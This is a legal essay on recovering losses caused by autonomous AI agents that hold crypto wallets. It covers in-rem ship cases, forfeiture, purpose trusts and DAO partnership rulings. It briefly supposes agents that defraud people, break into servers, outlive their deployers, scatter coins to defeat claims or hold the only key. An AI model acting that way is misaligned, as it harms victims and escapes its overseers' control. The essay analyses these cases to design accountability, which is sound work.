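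The government admitted that the owners had never authorised or contemplated any of this. The owners lost the ship but kept its cargo. Story reasoned that treating the ship as the offender was the only adequate way to suppress such wrongs or secure compensation for the victims. In this case the forfeiture did not compensate the victims, because the statute gave the proceeds to the government and the captors.

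In *The China* (1868), the US Supreme Court helped a victim by holding the ship itself liable. New York required foreign ships to take a licensed local pilot, and the first pilot to offer his services had a right to the job. In July 1863, the gross mismanagement of one such pilot caused the British steamship China to hit and sink the brig Kentucky. The China's owners argued that they should not have to pay for the mistakes of a man whom the law had forced on them. Justice Noah Swayne agreed that they had no choice, but ruled that the ship's liability came from maritime law, not from the rule that employers answer for their employees, so it did not matter whose employee the pilot was. He added that a right to sue only the pilot "would frequently be a mere delusion", since few pilots could pay for a ship.

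Swayne also explained that the lien stays with the ship "into whosesoever hands it may come". Without this rule, an owner could defeat the claim by selling the ship before it reached a port where the victim could arrest it. The rule can be hard on a buyer unaware of the collision, but buyers can ask the seller for a guarantee or a lower price. Victims who wait too long can also lose the lien. A similar rule for AI agents would stop a deployer from escaping claims by selling the agent and its wallet to a shell company.

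English judges at the time held the opposite in cases involving compulsory pilots: a ship was not liable if its owners were not. Parliament removed that exemption in a 1913 act, but English and American law still differed on whether the ship itself could be liable. In 1997 the House of Lords held that an action in rem is in substance an action against the ship's owners. If an agent has no owner, the older American idea that the thing itself is liable would help a claimant much more.

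### Civil forfeiture

In civil forfeiture the government brings the case, and the property usually has to be the proceeds of a crime or something used to commit one. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), Justice William Brennan, writing for the US Supreme Court, traced the practice to English statutes that let the Crown take ships and goods used to evade customs duties. He thought these statutes had probably merged the deodand with the old rule that felons and traitors forfeited their property. American common law never adopted the deodand, but colonial courts enforced the customs forfeitures, and Congress and the states later extended forfeiture to almost any property used in crime.

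The case shows how an owner can lose property without hearing about it. The company had leased a yacht to two people in Puerto Rico, and the authorities found marijuana on board. In July 1972 police seized the yacht, worth $19,800, and notified the two customers, who had registered it in their own names. Neither objected within the 15 days allowed, so the government kept it. The leasing company found out only when it tried to repossess the yacht over unpaid rent. Everyone agreed the company had known nothing about the drugs, but the court upheld the forfeiture. Brennan said it would be difficult to justify taking property from an owner who had done everything reasonable to prevent the crime, but the company had not shown that it had done so.

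Congress has since given owners more protection. Under a 2000 law, someone who owned the property at the time of the crime can keep it by proving that they did not know about the illegal use, or that they did all they reasonably could to stop it once they found out. A deployer who reported an escaped agent at once might qualify. People who acquired the property later generally have to show that they paid for it and had no reason to suspect it was subject to forfeiture. Heirs who inherited a deployer's wallet after the crime would probably not qualify, because they paid nothing for it.

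In a US case against cryptocurrency, investigators normally first get a seizure warrant from a judge and move the coins to a government wallet. Prosecutors then file a complaint that names the coins as the defendant. They notify anyone they know may have an interest in the coins and usually post a notice on a government website for at least 30 days. People who receive no direct notice generally have 60 days from the first day of posting to file a claim. Claimants must identify themselves and state their interest in the coins under penalty of perjury.

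If someone makes a valid claim, the government has to prove that the coins are more likely than not connected to a crime. If nobody makes one, the government asks for a default judgment. The judge checks the notice and the complaint, but nobody disputes the evidence. For property worth $500,000 or less, a federal agency can often complete an uncontested forfeiture without going to court. The agent in the earlier example had $400,000 in its wallet after causing a $300,000 loss, so its coins would fall under that limit.

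The coins then belong to the government. Victims can petition the Justice Department for a share, a process called remission, by documenting their losses. The department can pay them for money they lost as a direct result of the crime, if they did not contribute to it and have not been compensated elsewhere. It does not pay for lost interest or legal fees, and it normally divides the money in proportion to losses if there is too little for everyone. The victim in the example might recover the full $300,000. But the department has discretion over whether to grant remission, and a victim whose petition fails can ask it to reconsider but usually cannot get a court to overrule it.

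One of the largest completed cases began in November 2020, when the government sued approximately 69,370 bitcoin, then worth more than $1 billion. A hacker had stolen the coins from Silk Road, an online drug market, and held them almost untouched for seven years. The hacker, identified in court papers only as Individual X, signed an agreement handing the coins to the government. A company called Battle Born Investments then claimed that it had acquired rights to them through another person's bankruptcy. The courts rejected its claim for lack of evidence, and in October 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal. By then the coins were worth about $4.4 billion. The government won title to them without publicly naming the hacker, but it had needed the hacker's cooperation.

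### Is a digital asset property?

All these procedures assume the asset is property. In the Tornado Cash case, the Fifth Circuit said property has to be something a person can own, and an agent's coins probably meet that test.

English law had a different problem, which Yang (2025), in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, traces to the traditional categories of personal property. Judges had recognised only things in possession, such as a car or a gold coin, and things in action, which are rights enforceable by suing, such as a debt. Bitcoin fits neither category because it has no physical form and nobody owes the holder anything.

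The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* removed this obstacle for England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 2 December 2025. Its only substantive section provides that a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither category. The Act does not list the assets that qualify, so judges still have to decide which do. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the features they look for include whether other people can identify the thing, whether its holder can transfer it and whether somebody can control it exclusively.

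Coins in an agent's wallet seem to have all of these, for much the same reasons that they probably pass the Fifth Circuit's test.

The act is most useful to people whose coins an agent has stolen. They can argue that the coins still belong to them and ask for their return, which puts them ahead of other creditors. Someone whose records the agent destroyed has no such claim, because none of the money in the wallet was ever theirs.

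### When nobody owns it

Ownerless property in the UK generally goes to the Crown as *bona vacantia*, Latin for "vacant goods". This includes the estates of people who die without a will or close relatives. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, it also includes everything a company owned immediately before it dissolved, except property it held on trust for someone else. If a UK company dissolves while its agent is running, the coins already in the agent's wallet pass to the Crown automatically, even though officials don't have the key and may not know the wallet exists.

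The Crown does not take on a dissolved company's debts when it receives the company's property, so a victim cannot simply claim compensation from the Crown. The victim can instead ask a court to restore the company to the register, sue it, and then enforce the judgment against whatever property the company recovers. According to *Recovering assets of a dissolved company*, an official guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, the Crown normally sells such assets at full market value or disclaims them, but has no obligation to do either. If the Crown sells the property before a court restores the company, it generally has to pay the company the sale proceeds, minus the Crown's costs.

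Nobody has settled who owns what the agent earns after the company dissolves. The act covers what the company had immediately before dissolution, and a payment that arrives a year later was not yet among its assets. The Crown might argue that it owns these earnings because its property produced them, or because ownerless goods belong to it. A restored company would also have a good claim to them, since the law treats it as never having dissolved.

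A living deployer may also deliberately abandon an agent and any coins it holds. In the United States, abandoned property traditionally belongs to the first person who takes possession of it and intends to keep it. Taking possession of coins presumably requires the private key. The agent may have the key but cannot own anything, so the coins could stay ownerless until somebody else obtained the key. State unclaimed-property laws usually work through a bank or other company that holds the asset for its owner, and a wallet that only the agent controls has no such company.

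### A case against an agent's wallet

No court seems to have heard an action in rem over an AI agent, but existing procedures suggest how one might go.

The complaint would name the coins as the defendant and describe them as, say, "approximately 120 ether held at" a particular address. An address is unique, and anyone can look up its balance. Naming the agent instead would be a mistake, because it may have many copies and a judgment against software would produce no money.

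The court would then need a legal basis for hearing the case. Courts normally hear property disputes in the country where the property is, and apply that country's law. The Law Commission (2025), which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, explains why this is difficult for cryptocurrency. A file on a single laptop is wherever the laptop is. A file that a cloud company has split among servers in several countries has no single location, but a court can look to the company that controls it. Every computer in the Bitcoin network has a complete copy of the ledger and none has a special role, so a court has neither a single location nor a controlling company to look to. English judges have sometimes used the place where the coins' owner lives or does business, but they can't do that if the coins have no owner.

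The choice of law can decide who gets seized assets. In October 2026, a London court held that Chinese law determines whether fraud victims are entitled to a share of more than £5 billion in seized cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *Chinese Law To Govern Fraud Victims' £5B Bitcoin Claim*. The ruling made it more likely that the UK would keep the money. Location can also determine which government takes ownerless property. The Isle of Man Government's *Property of Dissolved Companies* notes that the island's treasury's right to a dissolved company's foreign assets depends on the law of the place where they are.

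The consultation page for the Law Commission's *Digital assets and electronic trade documents in private international law* proposes that, for fully decentralised systems, judges should weigh several factors to reach a just result, including the parties' legitimate expectations, instead of looking for a single applicable law. The commission also wants a new kind of court order to help people who have lost coins to fraud or hacking find out who took them or where they went. Sanitt, in *Digital assets and applicable law*, defends the traditional rule and argues that courts can still apply it to digital assets. US forfeiture law avoids some of this difficulty because prosecutors can sue in any federal district where part of the crime took place, even if the property is elsewhere.

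Next, the court would have to give notice. In 2022 an English judge let a fraud victim serve court papers by sending a digital token to the wallets involved. That could work if a person checks the wallet, but if the agent has been abandoned, it might be the only one to see the token.

The agent could not contest the case, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. It might pay a lawyer to appear, but the lawyer would need a client with an interest in the coins. An anonymous deployer could file a claim but would have to give a name and swear to owning the coins. That would give the victim someone to sue personally, so many deployers would probably stay away. Claims might also come from heirs, a bankruptcy official, unpaid server companies, customers who had paid for work they never got, and other victims. If no one filed a claim, the government would win by default.

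The court's judgment would settle who owns the coins, but somebody would still need the private key to move them.

### What the ship analogy gets wrong

In the cases against ships, courts did not have to find the owner at fault, but they still relied on somebody's wrongdoing. Nunez attacked other ships, and the pilot of the China was grossly negligent. In *Malek Adhel*, Story quoted an earlier opinion by Chief Justice John Marshall, who had accepted that "inanimate matter can commit no offence" but reasoned that a ship acts through its captain and crew. An AI agent that runs by itself has no captain or crew whose wrongdoing a court could attribute to it.

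*The Palmyra* established that civil forfeiture doesn't require a conviction, but the government still has to show that there was a crime. Fraud and computer break-ins generally require a person with a guilty state of mind. If an agent decides to defraud someone and no human intended or knew about it, there may have been no crime, and the government may have no ground for taking the coins. Forfeiture therefore works best when a person used the agent to steal. A legislature could cover agents that act alone by allowing a claim whenever an agent does something that would be wrongful if a human did it.

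A more basic obstacle for private victims is that they have no lien on the agent's assets. Maritime liens arise only under maritime law, and only the government can bring a forfeiture case. Unless the coins were originally theirs, victims need a person to sue or a prosecutor willing to act for them. Congress could create a lien on agent-held assets and rank accident victims ahead of lenders, as it has for ships.

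Such a lien would be harder to enforce than one on a ship. A ship is a large object that has to visit ports to earn money, and it keeps its identity when its owner changes. An agent can empty its wallet in seconds, split the coins among hundreds of new addresses, or mix them with other people's. It would also be unfair to let the lien follow every coin. A server company that accepts an agent's payment in good faith can't check whether the agent has ever hurt anyone, and few businesses would take cryptocurrency if old claims came with it. A workable lien would probably have to bind anyone who took over the wallet or received coins from it as a gift, but not those the agent had paid for real goods and services. The agent could then reduce what its victims collect by continuing to pay its bills.

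## Purpose trusts: placing the agent's assets with a trustee

Claims against an agent's wallet are difficult because the coins may have no owner and the agent may be the only holder of the key. A deployer can avoid both problems by transferring the money to a trustee before launching the agent. The trustee, usually a trust company, then owns the money and keeps the key, so claimants still have somebody to sue after the deployer dies or dissolves.

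A trust involves three roles. The settlor provides the property and sets the terms, usually in a document called a trust deed. The trustee becomes the legal owner but has to use the property as the deed directs. The beneficiary benefits from the property and can sue the trustee for misusing it. If a woman gives a bank $100,000 to pay for her grandson's education, she is the settlor, the bank is the trustee and the grandson is the beneficiary. The bank can't spend the money on itself, and its creditors can't take the money if the bank fails.

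An AI agent can't be the beneficiary of a trust, because it isn't a legal person and can't sue. A deployer who wants to provide for an agent would need a purpose trust, whose assets serve a stated purpose, such as keeping the agent running, rather than named beneficiaries. English judges have refused to uphold most purpose trusts for more than two hundred years.

### Why English law wanted a beneficiary

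In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a woman left property to the bishop to spend on "benevolence and liberality", which was too broad to count as charity. Sir William Grant held the gift void because a trust needs somebody "in whose favour the court can decree performance". Without such a person, nobody could have sued the bishop if he had kept the property for himself. It went to the woman's next of kin.

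*Private purpose trusts in England and Wales* (Brown and Iwobi, 2025) traces the rule through later cases. In *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952), the judge struck down a trust whose purposes included protecting the independence of newspapers, again because nobody had a right to enforce it. A few years later, George Bernard Shaw's bequest for a new 40-letter alphabet also failed. Charitable trusts are exempt from the rule because the Attorney General can sue a trustee who misuses the money.

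Judges also allowed a few exceptions, mostly for looking after animals, maintaining graves and saying private masses. In 1889, a judge upheld a yearly payment to keep a dead man's horses and hounds for up to fifty years. Lawyers call these trusts of imperfect obligation, because the trustee may carry out the purpose but nobody can force them to. They can normally last only 21 years, because the common law limit is a human lifetime plus 21 years and a purpose has no lifetime. In *Re Endacott* (1960), the Court of Appeal refused to add to these exceptions, which Lord Justice Harman called "troublesome and anomalous".

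An AI agent is not on that list, and an English court seems unlikely to add one. *Re Denley* (1969) gives a trust for an agent a slightly better chance. The judge upheld a trust for a sports ground because identifiable people, mainly a company's employees, would benefit from it and could complain if the trustees neglected it. A trust for an agent that provides a free service to the members of a particular club might be valid for the same reason. A trust for an agent that trades on its own account would probably fail, and the money would go back to the deployer or the deployer's estate. An injured person with a good claim against the deployer could then recover from that money.

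The rule may be less firm than it looks. Brown and Iwobi cite a book that lists 65 cases in which English courts upheld purpose trusts, 52 of them in the higher courts. They also favour the trust scholar David Hayton's reading of *Morice*, under which a trust needs somebody to enforce it, but the settlor could name someone who isn't a beneficiary. Others think this would give too much power to a person the settlor has chosen, and would let people put property beyond the reach of creditors.

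### Statutes that allow purpose trusts

Many legislatures now allow purpose trusts, and most rely on Hayton's solution. The person who holds the trustee to the purpose is usually called an enforcer.

Most US states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law. The Minnesota Legislature's *Noncharitable Trust Without Ascertainable Beneficiary*, which enacts section 409 of the code, lets the deed name someone to enforce the trust and has a court appoint someone if the deed doesn't. Nobody can enforce the trust for more than 21 years. The Illinois General Assembly's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* adds that the trust then ends, and the trustee distributes what is left as the deed directs or, if it gives no directions, to the settlor if still alive. If the purpose fails earlier, the remaining money also tends to go to the settlor or the settlor's successors.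 Some states have changed the model, and the Wyoming version on FindLaw omits the 21-year limit.

Delaware's section 3556, which Counsel Stack reproduces, allows a trust for any declared purpose "that is not impossible of attainment". If the deed doesn't name an enforcer, the state's Court of Chancery appoints one. Unless the deed says otherwise, anyone with a more specific interest in the purpose than the general public has can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. But the deed can give the enforcer alone the right to sue. A Delaware trust of money or coins can last indefinitely. Under the Delaware Code's *Decedents’ Estates and Fiduciary Relations*, if the purpose becomes unlawful or the trust no longer serves any purpose, the court applies the property to something consistent with what the settlor wanted, rather than returning it to the settlor, unless the deed names another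 destination.

The Cayman Islands created their Special Trusts (Alternative Regime), or STAR, in 1997. Chambers' *STAR Trusts* explains that a STAR trust can serve purposes, benefit people, or do both. Only an enforcer can take the trustee to court. According to Walkers' *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2024), beneficiaries have no standing to enforce the trust. The trust can last forever. If its purpose becomes impossible, unlawful or obsolete, the trustee has to ask the court to rewrite the trust in line with its general intent. If the court can't do that, the trustee disposes of the property as if the trust had failed.

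The *Trusts (Jersey) Law 1984* makes a non-charitable purpose trust valid only if the deed provides for an enforcer and for a replacement whenever there is none. The trustee can't also be the enforcer, and must apply to the court if the enforcer refuses to act. The trust can continue indefinitely. If its purpose fails, the court can redirect the money to a similar purpose, and Heape notes that this power was widened in 2006. Guernsey has also dropped its time limit. Mourant's *Guernsey* describes the enforcer there as a separate person with a fiduciary duty (a legal duty of loyalty) to see that the trustee carries out the purpose.

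Scotland passed its own statute in 2024, which calls the enforcer a supervisor. The statute also lets anyone with an interest in the purpose ask a court to order the trustee to carry it out. Brown and Iwobi welcome the statute but point out that it sets no penalty for a supervisor who does nothing.

These differences affect how long a trust can support an agent that outlives its deployer. If a deployer set up a trust under section 409 in 2026, nobody could enforce it after 2047, even if the agent was still earning money. Any remaining assets would then go to the deployer or the heirs, whom a claimant might at least be able to sue. A Delaware or Jersey trust could keep paying the agent's bills for as long as the money lasted.

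### Crawford on AI companions

Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, gives a historical reason to think that an enforcer can stand in for a beneficiary. She argues that the beneficiary rule was a way to make sure somebody with a legal claim was watching the trustee, and was never a general theory of what trusts should do for human beings. On this view, purpose trusts have spread because the old rule had limitations, not because legislators forgot why it existed.

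Her hardest case is a trust to maintain an AI companion, a chatbot that someone has come to treat as a friend or partner. She thinks current law most likely allows a person to leave money to keep one running perpetually. In states that kept the 21-year limit, the trust could last only that long. The companion can't complain if the trustee overcharges for its servers or lets it stop working. It is also unclear who would notice, since the only person who talked to the companion every day is dead. With a trust for a horse, a neighbour might see that the animal was starving.

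Crawford would restrict purpose trusts rather than simply let people have what they want. She says that trust law's shift from protecting beneficiaries to carrying out settlors' wishes has pushed aside people with rights and given trustees more discretion. She also worries about the distribution of wealth, since living people can't use money tied up in a purpose. She would rename purpose trusts and put them in a separate category, with stricter duties for trustees, more oversight, time limits and caps on how much property a settlor can commit.

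Most of these proposals would also be useful for an agent that does business with strangers. A time limit would force somebody to decide whether the agent should keep running. A cap on the trust's assets is more doubtful. It makes sense for a companion that talks to nobody, but an agent that can cause a $300,000 loss ought to have at least that much in trust. Neither section 409, section 3556 nor the Jersey statute requires a settlor to provide a minimum sum. That safeguard belongs with Delaware's draft bill for companies run by AI agents.

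Her account of the beneficiary rule also leaves out the people the agent has harmed, who matter most here. An enforcer protects the purpose from a dishonest trustee, but someone the agent has defrauded needs protection from the agent and may want the trustee to spend money on something other than the purpose.

### Building a trust for an agent

The deployer would choose a trust company as trustee, transfer the starting money to it and sign the trust deed. The trustee would generate and keep the wallet's private key. The agent would get only delegated access to the wallet, with limits such as a daily spending cap. The deed would require all of the agent's earnings to go to addresses that the trustee controls.

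Suppose the fund has grown to $400,000, and the agent can spend up to $1,000 a day on servers and model use. If the agent starts wasting money and the trustee takes ten days to notice and cut off access, the fund loses at most $10,000. The cap protects the fund but doesn't limit the harm the agent can do to other people, since sending a fraudulent email costs very little.

In law, the trustee would be making these payments with the help of software. The Jersey statute allows a settlor to give someone else the power to direct how the trustee manages the property, and a trustee who follows such directions commits no breach of trust. The statute uses the word "person" for the holder of this power, so a deployer presumably couldn't give it to the agent. The deed could instead authorise the trustee to make payments that the agent proposes within the limits. The trustee would still have to act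 with the care of a prudent person, and no Jersey deed can excuse a trustee's fraud, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. A trustee that never checked what the agent was buying would therefore risk liability.

The enforcer would receive the accounts and could sue if the trustee ignored the limits or took too much in fees. The enforcer should probably understand software and should not be the deployer's business partner. A deployer might also want to give the enforcer access to the agent's logs. Mourant notes that a STAR enforcer has the same right to information about the trust as an ordinary beneficiary, but the trust's financial information may not show how the agent earns its money.

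This arrangement deals well with a deployer who disappears, because the trustee owns the fund and the deployer's death or dissolution doesn't leave it without an owner. The trust also doesn't depend on one trustee. In Jersey, a sole trustee can't resign and leave the post empty, and a trust doesn't fail because it has too few trustees. If the last trustee dies or goes into liquidation and the deed provides no working way to appoint another, the executor or liquidator can do so. The new trustee needs the keys, so the trust company should keep secure copies and a written procedure for handing them over.

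A trust can also help identify the deployer. Mondaq points out that the trustee of a STAR trust must be, or include, a licensed Cayman trust company, which has to verify who its customers are. That will put off anyone who wants to release an agent anonymously. A trust company might also turn away an honest deployer because it doesn't want to be responsible for an agent it doesn't understand.

### Writing injured people into the deed

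A trust deed that says only "keep this agent running" could leave an injured person worse off than if there were no trust. Both section 409 and section 3556 generally confine the property to its intended use, so a trustee who voluntarily paid a victim might breach the trust, and the enforcer could object. The money would also no longer belong to the deployer, so a judgment against the deployer would not ordinarily give the victim any right to it.

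The legal scholar Alexandra Braun raises a general version of this problem in her criticism of the Scottish statute, which Brown and Iwobi discuss. She warns that people could create funds that are effectively "unowned", because they have no beneficiaries and the creditors of the settlor and the trustee can't reach them. Brown and Iwobi reply that Scottish courts can refuse to uphold a trust that is illegal or contrary to public policy, and can redirect the money if the purpose becomes inappropriate. These powers help in extreme cases, but keeping a useful agent running is neither illegal nor obviously against public policy. Courts can also undo transfers a deployer made to cheat creditors, though this is harder if the deployer set up the trust years before the agent hurt anyone.

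The better solution is to make compensation one of the trust's purposes. The deed could require the trustee to pay anyone who proves to an independent arbitrator that the agent caused them a loss, up to the amount of that loss. It could let claimants recover without proving fault, so that they would be compensated even for harm nobody could have foreseen, which negligence does not cover. It could also require the trustee to keep a reserve for claims and to pay claims before renewing the agent's servers.

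A victim's right to insist on payment would depend on where the trust is. A Jersey trust can have both purposes and beneficiaries, and it can define beneficiaries as a class, so the deed could include "people who have suffered a loss that the agent caused". Victims could then sue the trustee as beneficiaries. In the Cayman Islands, they would have to persuade the enforcer to sue. In Scotland, they could argue that they have an interest in the compensation purpose. In Delaware, the same argument might work for getting a new enforcer appointed, unless the deed excludes it. Under section 3556, receiving money from the trust doesn't by itself make someone a beneficiary, so a Delaware deed should give victims their rights expressly.

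A promise outside the deed may be simpler. The trustee could buy liability insurance or include a promise to pay in the agent's terms of business. Customers could rely on that promise as a contract, but a stranger whose server the agent had broken into would have no contract and would still need the deed.

### When the fund pays and when the trustee pays

Even if the trust deed has no compensation clause, outsiders can still bring some claims against the trustee under the general law. The main question is whether the money comes from the trust's assets or the trustee's own.

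Section 1010 of the Uniform Trust Code separates the trustee's personal liability from the fund's. The Maine Legislature's *Limitation on personal liability of trustee* makes a trustee personally liable for torts committed while running the trust only if the trustee was personally at fault. Either way, the injured person can sue the trustee "in the trustee's fiduciary capacity", and any award comes out of the fund. Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 736.1013* shows that Florida has the same rule, and that whether the trustee or the fund should bear the cost can be settled afterwards.

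Suppose the agent causes a loss of $500,000 and the fund holds $400,000. If the fund is liable but the trustee did nothing wrong, the victim can collect at most $400,000. If the trustee carelessly ignored warnings that the agent was attacking other people's computers, the victim can also seek the remaining $100,000 from the trustee's own money. A large trust company could easily pay this, but a shell company that the deployer set up to act as trustee could not.

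Contracts work differently. *Trustees can't face individual liability for alleged breach* (2026) describes a Massachusetts appeal involving a trust that sold a property for $1.61 million in 2021 without paying fees it owed the plaintiffs. The trial judge held the trustees personally liable. The appeals panel upheld the judgment for breach of contract but reversed the ruling against the trustees personally, because the state's version of section 1010 protects trustees from personal liability on a trust's contracts. A server company with an unpaid bill would likewise normally have to recover the money from the trust fund. If the trustee had already paid everything out, the company might recover little even if it won.

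In Jersey, someone who knows they are dealing with a trustee can claim only against the trust fund. Anyone else can claim against the trustee personally, and the trustee can then recover the money from the fund. If an agent's website mentions the trust, its customers would therefore be limited to the fund. The provision covers a trustee who is "a party to any transaction or matter", and it isn't clear whether that includes a claim by a stranger the agent injures. In England, the trustee is personally liable by default but can recover the money from the fund if it acted properly.

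Section 1010 lets a victim claim against the fund for a tort, but only if somebody committed one. If the agent defrauds a customer even though the trustee took every reasonable precaution, the trustee may have committed no tort, and software can't commit one. The section also covers obligations that arise from owning or controlling trust property, which would help the victim if a legislature made an agent's owner strictly liable for its acts. Until then, a compensation clause that doesn't depend on fault protects the victim better than the general law does.

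### When the agent already has the only key

This arrangement depends on the trustee having control from the start. A deployer who has already sealed the key inside a trusted execution environment might try to save the arrangement by naming the agent itself as trustee.

Winston Ma, who teaches at NYU School of Law, compares AI agents with trustees in Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026). OpenClaw is open-source software for running agents that start themselves on a timer and work without waiting for instructions. Ma finds that such agents resemble trustees in that they have standing authority, use their own judgment, and act in someone else's interests. But an agent can't hold legal title or be sued, and its "fiduciary duty" is ultimately a system prompt, the standing instructions that its operator writes.

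The last difference seems the most serious. A court can order a human trustee to repay what is missing, remove the trustee from office, or jail one who defies its orders, but it can't do any of this to a system prompt. The Jersey statute also defines a trustee as a "person", which can include a company but not software. Some US states, such as Idaho and Utah, have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI through what Liebman (2026) calls "nonpersonhood statutes".

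If the deployer had validly created a trust before losing control, a court could probably appoint a proper trustee afterwards. Courts have long held that a trust doesn't fail for lack of a trustee, so the trust could survive even if the deployer had named the agent as trustee, or a person who later died. The new trustee would become the legal owner of the coins and could sue anyone who had taken them, but would still need the private key to move them. Delaware's statute generally makes a successor trustee responsible only for property that its predecessor delivers, and the agent would have delivered nothing.

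If the deployer never created a trust, there is no trustee position for a court to fill. An ordinary trust requires a settlor who intended to create one, and someone who launched an agent and then abandoned it probably did not intend to.

A court can sometimes impose a trust that nobody intended, called a constructive trust, to make people give up property that they can't in good conscience keep. If a human steals coins, the court can declare that the thief holds them for the victim. When the thief is an agent, there may be no human to bind. A court could perhaps say that the deployer, as the coins' legal owner, holds them for the victim of the theft, but this wouldn't help victims of other kinds of harm.

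A constructive trust is more useful against people who have received money from the agent. If the agent passed stolen coins to its deployer, a court could order the deployer to return them. It could also order an heir who received them as a gift to return them, even if the heir knew nothing about the theft. A server company that provided a real service and had no reason to suspect the theft could normally keep its payment.

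## DAO statutes and companies without members

A purpose trust needs a trustee willing to look after the agent's money. A deployer could instead put the wallet into an organisation that is a legal person, so that the organisation owns the coins and a claimant can sue it. Several legislatures now let DAOs, groups governed through smart contracts, register as legal persons. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that an ordinary company can also outlast its last owner and act on a program's output.

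Registration is optional, and many DAOs have gone without it. Some of their founders seem to have hoped that without a company, there would be nobody to sue.

### DAOs that never registered

In California, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they meant to. Each partner is normally liable for all of the partnership's debts. Someone who wins $300,000 from a partnership of ten can collect the full amount from the richest partner, who then has to ask the other nine for their shares.

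The first DAO to test these rules ran a platform for borrowing cryptocurrency and betting on its price. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner had built the platform through their company, bZeroX. In August 2021 the company handed control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, whose members voted with tokens. The handover included administrator keys that could change the code, suspend trading and move users' funds. Ooki's token holders could therefore control their platform, whereas nobody could change the Tornado Cash pools.

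In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO for running an unregistered exchange. The agency then had to serve the court papers on an organisation with no address, no officers and mostly anonymous members. It sent them through the help chat box on Ooki's website and posted them in the DAO's discussion forum.

Four outside groups, including the venture capital firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, told the court that this was not enough and that nobody can sue a DAO because it is a technology. Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected both arguments in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2022). The CFTC was suing the token holders as a group, and they had used the keys to run the platform. California recognises a group as an unincorporated association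 if two or more persons join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. Orrick added that fairness favoured treating Ooki as a legal entity because the platform was breaking the law and "someone must be responsible".

Service through a chat box was new, but Orrick thought it reasonable for an organisation that had made itself reachable only online. The service reached the DAO's members, who discussed the lawsuit in the forum and held an informal vote on how to respond. As a precaution, Orrick also had the CFTC serve Bean and Kistner, who still held tokens.

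Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO. Anyone who did might have shown themselves to be a member, and so personally liable, according to the lawyer Jason Civalleri in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*. On 8 June 2023, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), Judge Orrick entered a default judgment. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, banned Ooki from breaking the same rules again and ordered the removal of its website. According to the CFTC (2023), the order also applied to companies that hosted the site or registered its domain name.

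It is less clear who had to pay. Orrick had said that the CFTC might not be able to make individual token holders pay a penalty meant to come out of the DAO's treasury. In a separate settlement with Bean and Kistner, the CFTC took the view that members who had voted their tokens were personally liable for the DAO's violations. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because she thought this would discourage people from voting.

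### Which members owe the debts

Meanwhile, nineteen of the platform's users, who had lost a total of $1.7 million, sued for compensation, claiming that the DAO had been negligent and that its members were partners. On 5 November 2021 a hacker had emailed a malicious Word document to one of the platform's developers, obtained the developer's private keys and taken about $55 million. The platform ran on three blockchains, and the hacker emptied it on the two where the DAO had not finished its security work. The DAO had approved a compensation plan, but the users alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years.

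In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), Judge Larry Burns of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California let most of the case continue. The law firm Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* describes the ruling as apparently the first to examine closely what a DAO is under state law. Burns found it plausible that the DAO was a partnership, since token holders could vote on how to run it and pay themselves from its treasury. On the facts alleged, every token holder was a partner.

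The defendants called this a radical expansion of partnership law. Burns replied that the founders could have registered a company with limited liability but had chosen not to. He quoted Kistner telling users that regulators would be powerless because "we've given it all to the community".

Burns kept Kistner and two investment firms, Hashed International and AGE Crypto, in the lawsuit. He found it reasonable to infer that they held tokens, because they had allegedly taken part in decisions that only token holders could make. He dismissed the claims against bZeroX, which had dissolved before the hack, and against Leveragebox, a company that operated part of the platform but was not alleged to have held tokens. He also dismissed the claims against Bean, although he thought Bean had probably held tokens too.

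His definition of a partner is awkward because it includes every token holder, which makes some of the hack's victims partly responsible for the debt the DAO owed them. These victims had lost the DAO's own tokens, and the compensation plan gave them replacements.

A later case used a narrower definition. Lido DAO pools people's ether and stakes it, which means locking it up as a security deposit to earn rewards for helping run the Ethereum network. According to the complaint, Lido had more than $30 billion staked at a time and earned about $50 million a year in fees. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's tokens on an exchange in 2023, sold them at a loss, and sued Lido and four of its investors for selling unregistered securities.

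In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), also decided by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lido did not respond, but a company called Dolphin CL appeared and argued that Lido was only software. Judge Vince Chhabria remarked that the investors "do not have the audacity to argue that Lido is just software". He rejected Dolphin CL's argument because the complaint described an organisation with a treasury, votes and more than 70 employees.

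Samuels did not claim that every token holder was a partner, only those able to take a meaningful part in running Lido. Chhabria accepted this for the purposes of the ruling and looked at what each investor had done:

- Paradigm had allegedly guided Lido's development.
- Andreessen Horowitz had bought $70 million of tokens and announced that it would take part in governance.
- Dragonfly was a closer call, but it had used its tokens to vote for a sale of more tokens to itself and said it looked forward to being more active.
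- Robot Ventures had allegedly done nothing but buy tokens, so Chhabria dismissed the claim against it.

In *Sarcuni* and *Samuels*, the judges were ruling at an early stage and assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so neither ordered anyone to pay. The rulings still suggest a real risk for investors, which under Chhabria's approach is greatest for those who get involved. A large investor who pushes for better security could owe the DAO's debts, while one who ignores the DAO probably would not. The partnership rule is very valuable to claimants because it lets them seek money from wealthy venture capital firms rather than an anonymous organisation.

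### When the only participant is an AI agent

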